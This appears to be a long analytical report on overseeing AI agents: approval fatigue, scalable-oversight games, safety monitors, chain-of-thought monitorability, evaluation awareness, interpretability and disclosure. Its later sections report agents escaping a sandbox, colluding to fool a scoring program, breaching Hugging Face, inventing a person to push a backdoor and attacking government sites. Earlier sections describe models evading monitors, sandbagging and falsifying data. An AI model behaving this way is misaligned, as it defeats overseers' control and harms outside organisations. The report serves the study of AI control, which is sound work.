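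When people pay less attention to a better system, the risk does not always rise, because the system also makes fewer errors. The loss of attention matters most where supervision was good to begin with. Among the testers, the share of dangerous commands missed was already 83% and rose to 95% over a session, an increase of about a seventh. An agent that proposed a quarter fewer dangerous commands would more than make up for that. But suppose a specialist catches 95% of errors before they reach a hospital's records, then comes to trust the system too much and catches only 80%. The share missed rises from 5% to 20%, so the new system has to make a quarter as many errors just to keep harm from rising.

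### From approving to interrupting

In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's engineers reported 93% in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, so the share of rejections may have fallen from 7% to 3%. This could be because the agent proposes fewer bad commands or because users pay less attention.

Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9%. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they engage more with a plan than with a single command. They may also reject plans more often because plans involve matters of taste, such as which of two designs to use.

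Many users avoid some or all of the requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

Experience makes people more willing to delegate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users by the number of sessions they had completed.

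| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which all actions run without approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The comparison doesn't follow a fixed group of people, so those who stay for hundreds of sessions may have been more inclined to trust the agent from the start.

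The longest periods of unattended work also grew. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Better models alone should have made it jump with each release, but it rose smoothly, so users' growing trust, harder tasks and product improvements probably also contributed. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

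Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in how users supervise, rather than a loss of supervision. In its view, beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall in interventions may therefore reflect better work by the agent rather than less careful supervision.

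The increase in interruptions shows that experienced users are still paying some attention, but it is weaker evidence that they are guarding against harm. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. Other users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most of these reasons concern getting the job done.

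Interrupting also works only if the person is watching and the action lasts long enough for them to stop it. A user can halt an agent that spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file and lose little, but a command that deletes a database may finish before the user has read it. Replacing approval with interruption is therefore reasonable for work that people can undo, but it removes most of the protection against sudden, permanent harm.

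People were also less involved in harder tasks on Anthropic's public interface for developers. Some form of human involvement was present in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks, compared with 67% in highly complex ones such as writing a compiler. Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex tasks. The figures rely on Claude's classification of the records, and they would miss any later review by customers that Anthropic can't see.

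The agent can make up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions bring the person back when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but they don't help when it is confidently wrong.

### Supervision by weaker AI

People may eventually be too slow, or know too little, to supervise the most capable AI systems. Researchers have therefore proposed "scalable oversight", in which a trusted, weaker AI system helps people supervise a stronger, untrusted one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well this works as the capability gap between the two systems grows.

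They turned supervision into a game between a "Guard", the weaker model that supervises, and a "Houdini", the stronger model that tries to get past it. Many language models played each other in both roles, and the researchers calculated ratings from the results with the Elo system used in chess. If H and G are the two models' ratings at a particular game, then:

**chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))**

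Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the chance is only 9%.

The capability gap is measured separately, as the difference between the two models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A model with a general lead of 400 points may have a larger or smaller lead at a particular game, because extra ability helps more in some games than in others. Extra ability also makes no difference at either extreme. A model too weak to understand a game won't play it better if it is only slightly stronger, and a perfect noughts-and-crosses player cannot improve.

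The researchers used four games. The last column gives the estimated chance of successful supervision at a capability gap of 400 points.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | What greater ability changes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, find the secret killer among the players | Both sides improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The Guard improves; the Houdini does not | 51.7% |
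| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | The Houdini improves much faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | The Guard improves; the Houdini hardly does | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap widens. Debate has the highest success rate, but at 51.7% it is hardly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Encouragingly, more capable judges did better in debate, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, the trend favoured the attacker. Stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

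These estimates already assume that people use the weaker systems in the best way, which may involve several steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger. If the check succeeds, the second model becomes trusted and checks a third, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose a Houdini is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. Suppose the game also favours the supervisor, giving a Guard a 400-point lead over an equally capable Houdini. With a single step, the Houdini leads by 400 points and the Guard has a 9% chance of winning. With two steps of 400 points each, the sides are even at each step, so the overall chance is 50% × 50%, or 25%. Four steps give 33%. A fifth lowers the result slightly, because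 the easier checks no longer make up for the additional chance of failure. If the game doesn't favour the supervisor, a single check is best.

Even a low failure rate adds up if a company has to repeat the process. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which any single failure means permanent loss of control. With a 1% chance of failure in each round, the company's chance of still being in control falls to half after 69 rounds.

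The games give only a rough idea of the danger. The researchers instructed the models to deceive, and a model that has learned to deceive in training may behave differently. In Wargames, the models only described their escape plans, and another model decided whether the plans worked. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The models were also much less capable than those of 2026. The direction of each trend is therefore more useful than the percentages. The trends suggest choosing forms of supervision where the supervisor starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the supervised system does.

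### Approvals, audits and monitors

The simplest remedy is to ask people for approval less often. IMDA recommends requiring it for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as sending a payment, and unusual behaviour such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its task. Only 0.8% of almost a million actions sampled from Anthropic's developer interface appeared irreversible, so asking less often could greatly reduce the work and cost of review. According to *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by an executive at the database company MongoDB, McKinsey found that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent.

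Fewer requests should also keep people more alert, but even without fatigue, people in the tester experiment rejected only about 17% of dangerous commands, so the content of the requests probably has to change too. IMDA recommends short requests that state the risk, and a written justification from the reviewer for high-risk actions. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands in plain language, including their side effects. It also asks again if a command looks suspicious, even when the user has approved similar ones before. Both are sensible responses to people clicking through requests, although IMDA gives no figures on how many more mistakes people catch as a result.

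Companies can also audit their reviewers. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since a low rejection rate or very fast responses may mean that reviewers are approving everything. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose ten of 1,000 actions are harmful. A careful reviewer rejects eight of them and two harmless ones. A careless reviewer rejects ten actions at random and probably catches none of the harmful ones. Both reject 1% of actions. If a better model then proposes only one harmful action in 1,000, the careful reviewer's rejection rate will fall even if they are just as careful.

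Planting a dangerous request, as the tester experiment did, measures attention much more directly. Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A company could reduce this problem by telling staff that it occasionally plants test requests and identifying each one immediately afterwards. Planted tests would also show whether a recruiter who approves an AI's shortlist is still reading the applications. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection, which protects applicants only if those people use their own judgement.

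The third remedy is a technical monitor. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a separate AI model checks potentially harmful actions before they run and blocks those that are destructive or go beyond what the user authorised. In one internal case, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The monitor blocked the attempt. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use those explanations to get an action approved.

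Anthropic and Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the monitor in several ways.

| Test | Dangerous actions the monitor missed |
|---|---|
| The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what a user wanted | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo's artificial attacks, before improvements | 12% |
| Apollo's artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% |

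The 17% is the most realistic figure but also the least certain, because it represents only about nine missed actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

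A stricter monitor would miss fewer actions but interrupt more often. The first stage of the system, a quick yes-or-no check, missed 6.6% of the 52 real actions it should have flagged, and it also flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a second, more careful stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In 10,000 harmless actions, false alarms would fall from 850 to 40. A company could choose the stricter setting for its payroll server and the looser one for a test machine.

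The monitor did better than the testers. It blocked 800 commands that they approved, and they rejected only six that it allowed. A second safeguard is much less useful when it misses the same things as the first, and the testers missed all but six of the 116 commands that the monitor missed. The two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups of users may have had different habits and tasks, so auto mode's monitor may not account for the whole difference.

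None of these tests shows how well the monitor will do against much more capable agents. If Anthropic improves the agent and leaves the monitor unchanged, the capability gap between them will grow, as it did in the oversight games. But a monitor can check the thousandth command as carefully as the first, and in the tester study the monitor's success rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That makes sense if an expert has time to study the change, but much less if a tired user is answering yet another permission request. Auto mode also returns to manual approval after the monitor has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user then has to judge the cases that the agent and the monitor could not resolve, possibly after an hour of not watching. This is very close to the takeover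 that Bainbridge described. The user would need at least a short account of what the agent was trying to do and why the monitor stopped it.

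## Whether systems become harder to understand as they become more capable

Outsiders may not know what an agent was trying to do, either because nobody understands why it acted or because the developer knows more than it publishes. These problems are separate, since a company could publish all its test results and still be unable to explain its model's decisions.

TR 5469 warns that easily understood systems sometimes make worse decisions. Recent language models partly avoid this trade-off, because writing out their reasoning in ordinary language makes them better at hard tasks and gives supervisors something to read.

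### Written reasoning

Developers train reasoning models to write a "chain of thought" before they answer or act. An IT agent might write that an account is locked, that company rules require a manager's consent and that it will look up the manager. A monitor can read this and raise an alarm before the agent acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why such monitoring can work.

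Models need to write to solve hard problems. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers for each token they produce. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it down and reads it again. A long enough chain of steps therefore has to go through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

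Models also often write out their reasoning from habit, even when they could manage without it. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training, and others have explained that they were transferring money because a website told them to. This helps supervisors catch misbehaviour on easy tasks, but the habit can disappear more easily than the need to write out reasoning on harder ones.

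Neither reason guarantees that the text is complete. A model could write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, and some damaging acts, such as deleting a database, hardly require any. Korbak and colleagues also describe four developments that could make the text less useful:

- **More reinforcement learning:** If developers reward only correct results, the reasoning may drift away from readable English.
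- **Grading the reasoning:** If developers penalise reasoning that looks bad, the text may stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions.
- **Indirect pressure:** The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasant answers may also change how it writes its reasoning.
- **New designs:** Some experimental models reason in internal numbers instead of words.

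All four depend on developers' decisions. But greater capability could have the same effect without any of them, because a model that can do more in a single pass through its layers needs to write out less of its reasoning.

Grading a model's reasoning might teach it to reason more safely, and Korbak and colleagues accept that a large improvement in behaviour could justify a small loss of visibility into that reasoning. They ask developers to measure the loss and consider it when deciding whether to train or release a model.

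### Measuring what a monitor can tell

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an inexpensive measure in which a language model grades the reasoning on legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (roughly, whether it contains the steps behind the answer).

OpenAI tests more directly whether a monitor can work out what a model did. It uses a set of tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one model performs a task, a second model reads some of the record and answers a question about it, and the researchers compare the answer with what really happened. The questions are of three kinds:

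- **Influence:** The researchers add a hint to the task. Can the monitor tell whether the hint changed the answer?
- **Process:** A maths problem has only a few possible solutions. Can the monitor tell which theorems the model used?
- **Outcome:** The researchers can check whether a model cheated on a programming task. Can the monitor tell too?

The main score is the product of two rates:

**monitorability = share of real cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared**

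A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags all work as cheating scores 0, because it clears no honest work.

Monitors generally work better when the model writes more, and much better when they have access to its reasoning than when they have only its actions. A customer can therefore make the model somewhat easier to monitor by paying for longer reasoning.

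### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. The result depends on what the monitor can read.

| What the monitor reads | Astra's monitorability compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning; the gap narrows as the reasoning gets longer |
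| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the decline in the first row comes from Astra writing shorter reasoning, which is more often empty and more likely to leave out the evidence a monitor needs. In two of the tests, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol even when it wrote as much. The researchers' intervention had changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a different, plausible explanation.

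The improvement in the second row is only partly reassuring. In some tests, Astra was more open about what had influenced its answers. In another, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding them.

OpenAI also measured how well models can control their written reasoning, for instance by using only lowercase letters when told to. In chains of thought about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Monitors depend on models being bad at this, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to disguise it. When a user asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else, it described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still answered correctly. However, the question needed only recall, so Astra had little reasoning to hide.

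With written reasoning switched off, Astra could complete many more tasks than earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found signs that the length of task a model can complete without it may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not currently plan to offer this mode to customers, but the result still weakens the argument from necessity, because Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning.

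OpenAI also told Astra to evade its monitors. The model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and in some sabotage exercises it avoided triggering the most urgent alarm. A stricter monitor that read both reasoning and actions caught nearly all the sabotage, although it may also raise many false alarms. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text, so the danger seems greatest for harmful tasks that require little reasoning.

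These exercises show what Astra can do when told to, but its ordinary behaviour seems to have improved. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal programming tasks with each model, and its monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The monitor may have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour, which could explain some of the difference. To explain all of it, the monitor's detection rate for Astra would have to be less than half its rate for Sol.

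OpenAI is still looking for the cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the reasoning to any significant extent, and quite confident that changes to the model's design did not cause the increase. Forkast, a news site, says a design called "recurrent depth" makes Astra's reasoning less legible, but OpenAI's documents do not confirm this. Unlike in earlier models, this control increased markedly during reinforcement learning. It also rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning, which suggests that capability plays a part but does not prove it.

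### Models that recognise tests

Supervisors also learn about a model from tests before release. These tests are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose two models misbehave in 2% of tasks, except that they never misbehave when they recognise a test. If the older model recognises half of its tests and the newer one recognises 90%, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 1% and 0.2%. The newer model then looks five times as safe, although both misbehave equally often in real use.

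A test can also exaggerate a system's danger. In a simulated cybersecurity exercise run by AISI, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, and it often considered in its reasoning whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly recognised the simulation, the exercise overstates the danger. AISI could not yet say how much this recognition affected Astra's behaviour.

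In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones, and asked it up to five questions about each record, such as whether somebody genuinely needed the answer. The score is roughly the chance that the model rates a random test session as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

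| Developer | Oldest model tested | Next model | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | none tested | 0.87 |

Recognition improved at all three companies. Google's figures are the clearest sign of progress between generations because they compare two models from the same product line, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's oldest entry, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, so part of Anthropic's improvement probably comes from model size. Comparisons between companies are less certain because the scores also depended on which model took part in the real sessions. All these models are now at least a generation behind the best.

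The benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and it relies on the model answering honestly. It does not show how often models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. OpenAI's replayed tasks give some evidence on unprompted awareness: Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so its better conduct doesn't seem to depend on awareness it expressed in its reasoning.

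In Apollo Research's tests, which were designed to provoke deception, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. However, Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

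A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models and found in each a pattern of internal activity that distinguished test questions from real conversations better than chance, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of honesty questions showed no sign of awareness. The internal signal also poorly predicted which responses would mention a test. OpenAI's analysis may therefore not have excluded every task that Astra recognised as a test.

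Heidari and colleagues also followed two of the models, from the Olmo family, through their training. The signal was already present after the initial training on text, so the ability to recognize tests doesn't start with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can still affect it, because the signal became stronger when the developers fine-tuned the models on example answers, then stayed about the same. Developers can also make tests more realistic, as OpenAI tried to do by replaying real work.

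### Looking inside the model

Researchers have become better at examining a model's internal activity, which could reveal reasoning that the model doesn't write down. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced a method for identifying the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

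At each layer, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers used 1,000 texts to calculate how small changes in this state affect the model's output on average, both immediately and later in the text. They can then translate any internal state into a ranking of words. Apart from a scaling step, the calculation is:

**word scores = W × J × h**

Here *h* is the internal state, *J* is its average effect on the final layer, and *W* converts the final layer into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the state would, on average, make the model most likely to produce.

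When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared in the ranking, although they were in neither the request nor the answer. In other examples, the method showed that the model had detected a bug in a program or possible hidden instructions in search results. When the researchers suppressed the internal representations behind these words, the model could still write fluently but did poorly at more complex internal reasoning. Some of the reasoning that a written chain of thought leaves out may therefore pass through a part of the model that people can partly read.

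This method could help with evaluation awareness. In some safety tests, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared inside the model, and removing the signals for these words could bring out harmful tendencies that the model had not shown before. The method also revealed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code.

But a supervisor cannot yet use the method as a lie detector. It produces separate words rather than an explanation, so the word "secretly" doesn't show who is hiding what. The basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Most of the model's processing happens outside the part the method describes. Gurnee and colleagues consider it approximate and incomplete, so the absence of a suspicious word is weak evidence of safety.

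The malicious model was also an easier case than a real investigation, because the researchers already knew what was wrong with it. The method requires access to the model's internal state, which customers of closed models don't have. A company with an IT agent would have to rely on the developer to run the analysis and report the results.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how much they publish about their main models, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Companies could submit their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information for six that did not.

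The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by six and Anthropic's by five.

The fall in the average score overstates the decline in transparency. The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers raised the standard for several indicators and added companies they had not scored before. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

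The scores do not consistently rise or fall with capability. IBM outscored Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which were known for more capable models but finished in the middle. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. A high score also doesn't mean that anyone understands the model, since the index gives the same credit for disclosing the water used in training as for disclosing a risk evaluation.

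For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information, up to the end of 2025, on 30 widely used agents built on these models. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries.

| Public information | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Capability benchmark results | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
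| Safety report on the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| Documented testing by an outside party | 3 |

These figures show what developers publish, which may be less than they test. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm tested the security of its agents but gives neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues asked every company for corrections, but only four gave substantive replies.

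A safety report on the underlying model can't fully replace one on the agent, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions. Companies that sell agent-building platforms leave some of the safety work to their customers, who can't inspect the model. Someone buying an IT agent may therefore receive a data security certificate but no figure for how often the agent exceeds its authority.

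Greater autonomy did not come with more disclosure about safety. Perplexity's Comet browser was among the most autonomous agents in the index, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of it. The large AI developers generally published the most about safety, and Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories. Outsiders know about Astra's lower monitorability because OpenAI measured it and published the result.

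### Capability, training or policy

Company policy explains limited disclosure more clearly than the other two possible causes of opacity do. Greater capability doesn't prevent a developer from publishing a model's safety tests, although competition and security give companies reasons to keep some details private.

Capability is more closely connected to the loss of written evidence. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read, even if nobody has trained it to conceal anything. Recognising tests also seems to be partly a general skill that improves as models get better at interpreting their situation. As with Mythos Preview's better conduct, however, nobody has separated the effects of capability and training well enough to say how much each contributes. Comparing models with similar abilities but different training would help separate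 them.

Even where greater capability makes a system harder to understand, its developer decides how to respond. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer could release an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training. OpenAI released Astra because it judged the improvement in behaviour to be more important than the loss of monitorability. It says it will not accept a further decline past a certain limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it has not said what that limit is.

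## Whether limits on what a system can do hold as it becomes more capable

A company can limit what a model is able to do even if it can't tell what the model is planning. If the IT agent can't reach the payroll server, it can't leak anyone's salary, however well it hides its reasoning. Singapore's advice on permissions and the industrial safety cage both rely on this idea. But limits protect the company only while they hold, and in 2026 AI agents got past several such limits.

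### Permitted and reachable actions

An agent's permitted actions are the ones its owner has approved. Its reachable actions are all those it could carry out with its tools if it tried. The reachable actions usually include some the owner has not approved. The agent's settings may allow more than the owner intended, perhaps because somebody left a password in a shared folder. The software that enforces the settings may also have flaws, which a skilled agent can use to do what the settings forbid.

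Suppose a company gives an agent only a browser and a command line, and asks it to download a printer driver and install it on a test laptop. The agent has just two tools, but its action space is large, because a command line can run any program on the laptop, including one the agent has just written, and a browser can use any website that accepts visitors. A stronger model might be able to do more with these tools than a weaker one.

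| Action | Permitted | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download the driver and install it | Yes | Can do it | Can do it |
| Open a colleague's files with a password saved on the laptop | No | Only if it stumbles on the password | Can do it |
| Reach a blocked website by way of an allowed one | No | Unlikely to think of it | Can do it |
| Take full control of the laptop through an unknown software flaw | No | Cannot do it | May be able to |

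The stronger model has no extra tools or permissions. It can reach more because it notices more openings and knows how to use them.

The number of openings matters too. Suppose the laptop can contact 20 internal services, and the agent has the same independent chance *p* of getting through each one to something it should not have:

**chance of getting through at least one = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰**

If, to use invented figures, a weak model has a 0.1% chance per service, its overall chance is 2%. A strong model with a 5% chance per service has an overall chance of 64%, which falls to just under 10% if the company cuts all but two of these connections. The owner can therefore greatly reduce an agent's reach without making the model weaker.

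An ordinary user account is a common limit of this kind, because it restricts what a program can do on a computer. OpenAI tested how well an unreleased model could defeat this limit on a common version of Linux, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws*. In mid-October, the model and the software around it produced 948 working ways for an ordinary user to take full control, at about $1,280 each. OpenAI concluded that if a computer lacks the latest security updates, a well-resourced attacker with even a limited account should be treated as having full control. OpenAI had told the model to look for such flaws, so the result shows what a strong model can do, not how an office agent would normally behave.

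### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each of the test's 898 tasks requires an agent to exploit a particular flaw. OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers so that the results would show the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox to contain the models. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately, but they could install software through an internal service that many of them shared. OpenAI published an account of what followed in August.

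| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents in training discover notes that other agents have left on the shared service |
| 26 May | By this date, agents have reached the internet through a flaw in the service; around the same time, an internal team notices forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in a test gain administrator control of the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
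| 4–6 July | The service breaks down under heavy use; staff discover the takeover and repair the service |
| 7–8 July | Cyber tests resume; agents find a new way to leave messages and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach and stops the test |

The agents ran their own code in Hugging Face's live systems, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a group of servers. They also took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face's security team needed two weeks to repair the damage, according to Infobae's account of the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November (*OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos*, 2026).

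OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. They were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records, and did not check OpenAI's account.

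Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete. The 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board.

The agents overcame a real barrier by using flaws that nobody had known about. After OpenAI closed one route, they found another within two days of the tests resuming. But OpenAI had made the barrier weaker than it needed to be. Many agents used the same password for the shared service, and staff had several chances to stop the tests earlier.

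A poorly enforced limit in May may have helped produce the model that overcame a different limit in July. The internal model that led the attack had trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open, and training sometimes rewarded it for getting around obstacles. In one exercise, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its interface had no way to do this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. The model that led the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, so size alone doesn't explain why it did most of the damage.

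### Other incidents

In late July, AISI ran a test 122 times across seven models, with no technical barrier between the agents and the outside world. It gave the agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, and switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but in 10 runs they acted against real people or organisations, as Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports.

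In the worst case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and invented a second person to vouch for it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

In another test, a misconfiguration gave OpenAI's models internet access after the cybersecurity firm Irregular had told them they had none. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a basic weakness in a real website. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation.

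Other agents got around restrictions on web access by using public websites as go-betweens. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, link at least some of this activity to OpenAI's agents and trace it back to March 2026 or earlier. The agents tried three times to hack public data providers, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues describe two more attempts, both crude and unsuccessful, against the US Department of Education and Canada's national archive. They found no case in their data where the agents obtained non-public information. California makes a more serious allegation in its lawsuit, claiming that OpenAI's agents entered a foreign government's databases containing health information.

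The Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, also found traces of agents that it believes were OpenAI's. According to its *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), the agents edited its sites without the approval that bots need, and tried but failed to break into a public note-taking tool. They also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no sign that they had compromised its systems or data.

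Such incidents continued after the Hugging Face breach, and not only in OpenAI's own tests. In October, during an outside alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and impersonated its staff. The agents did not access private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

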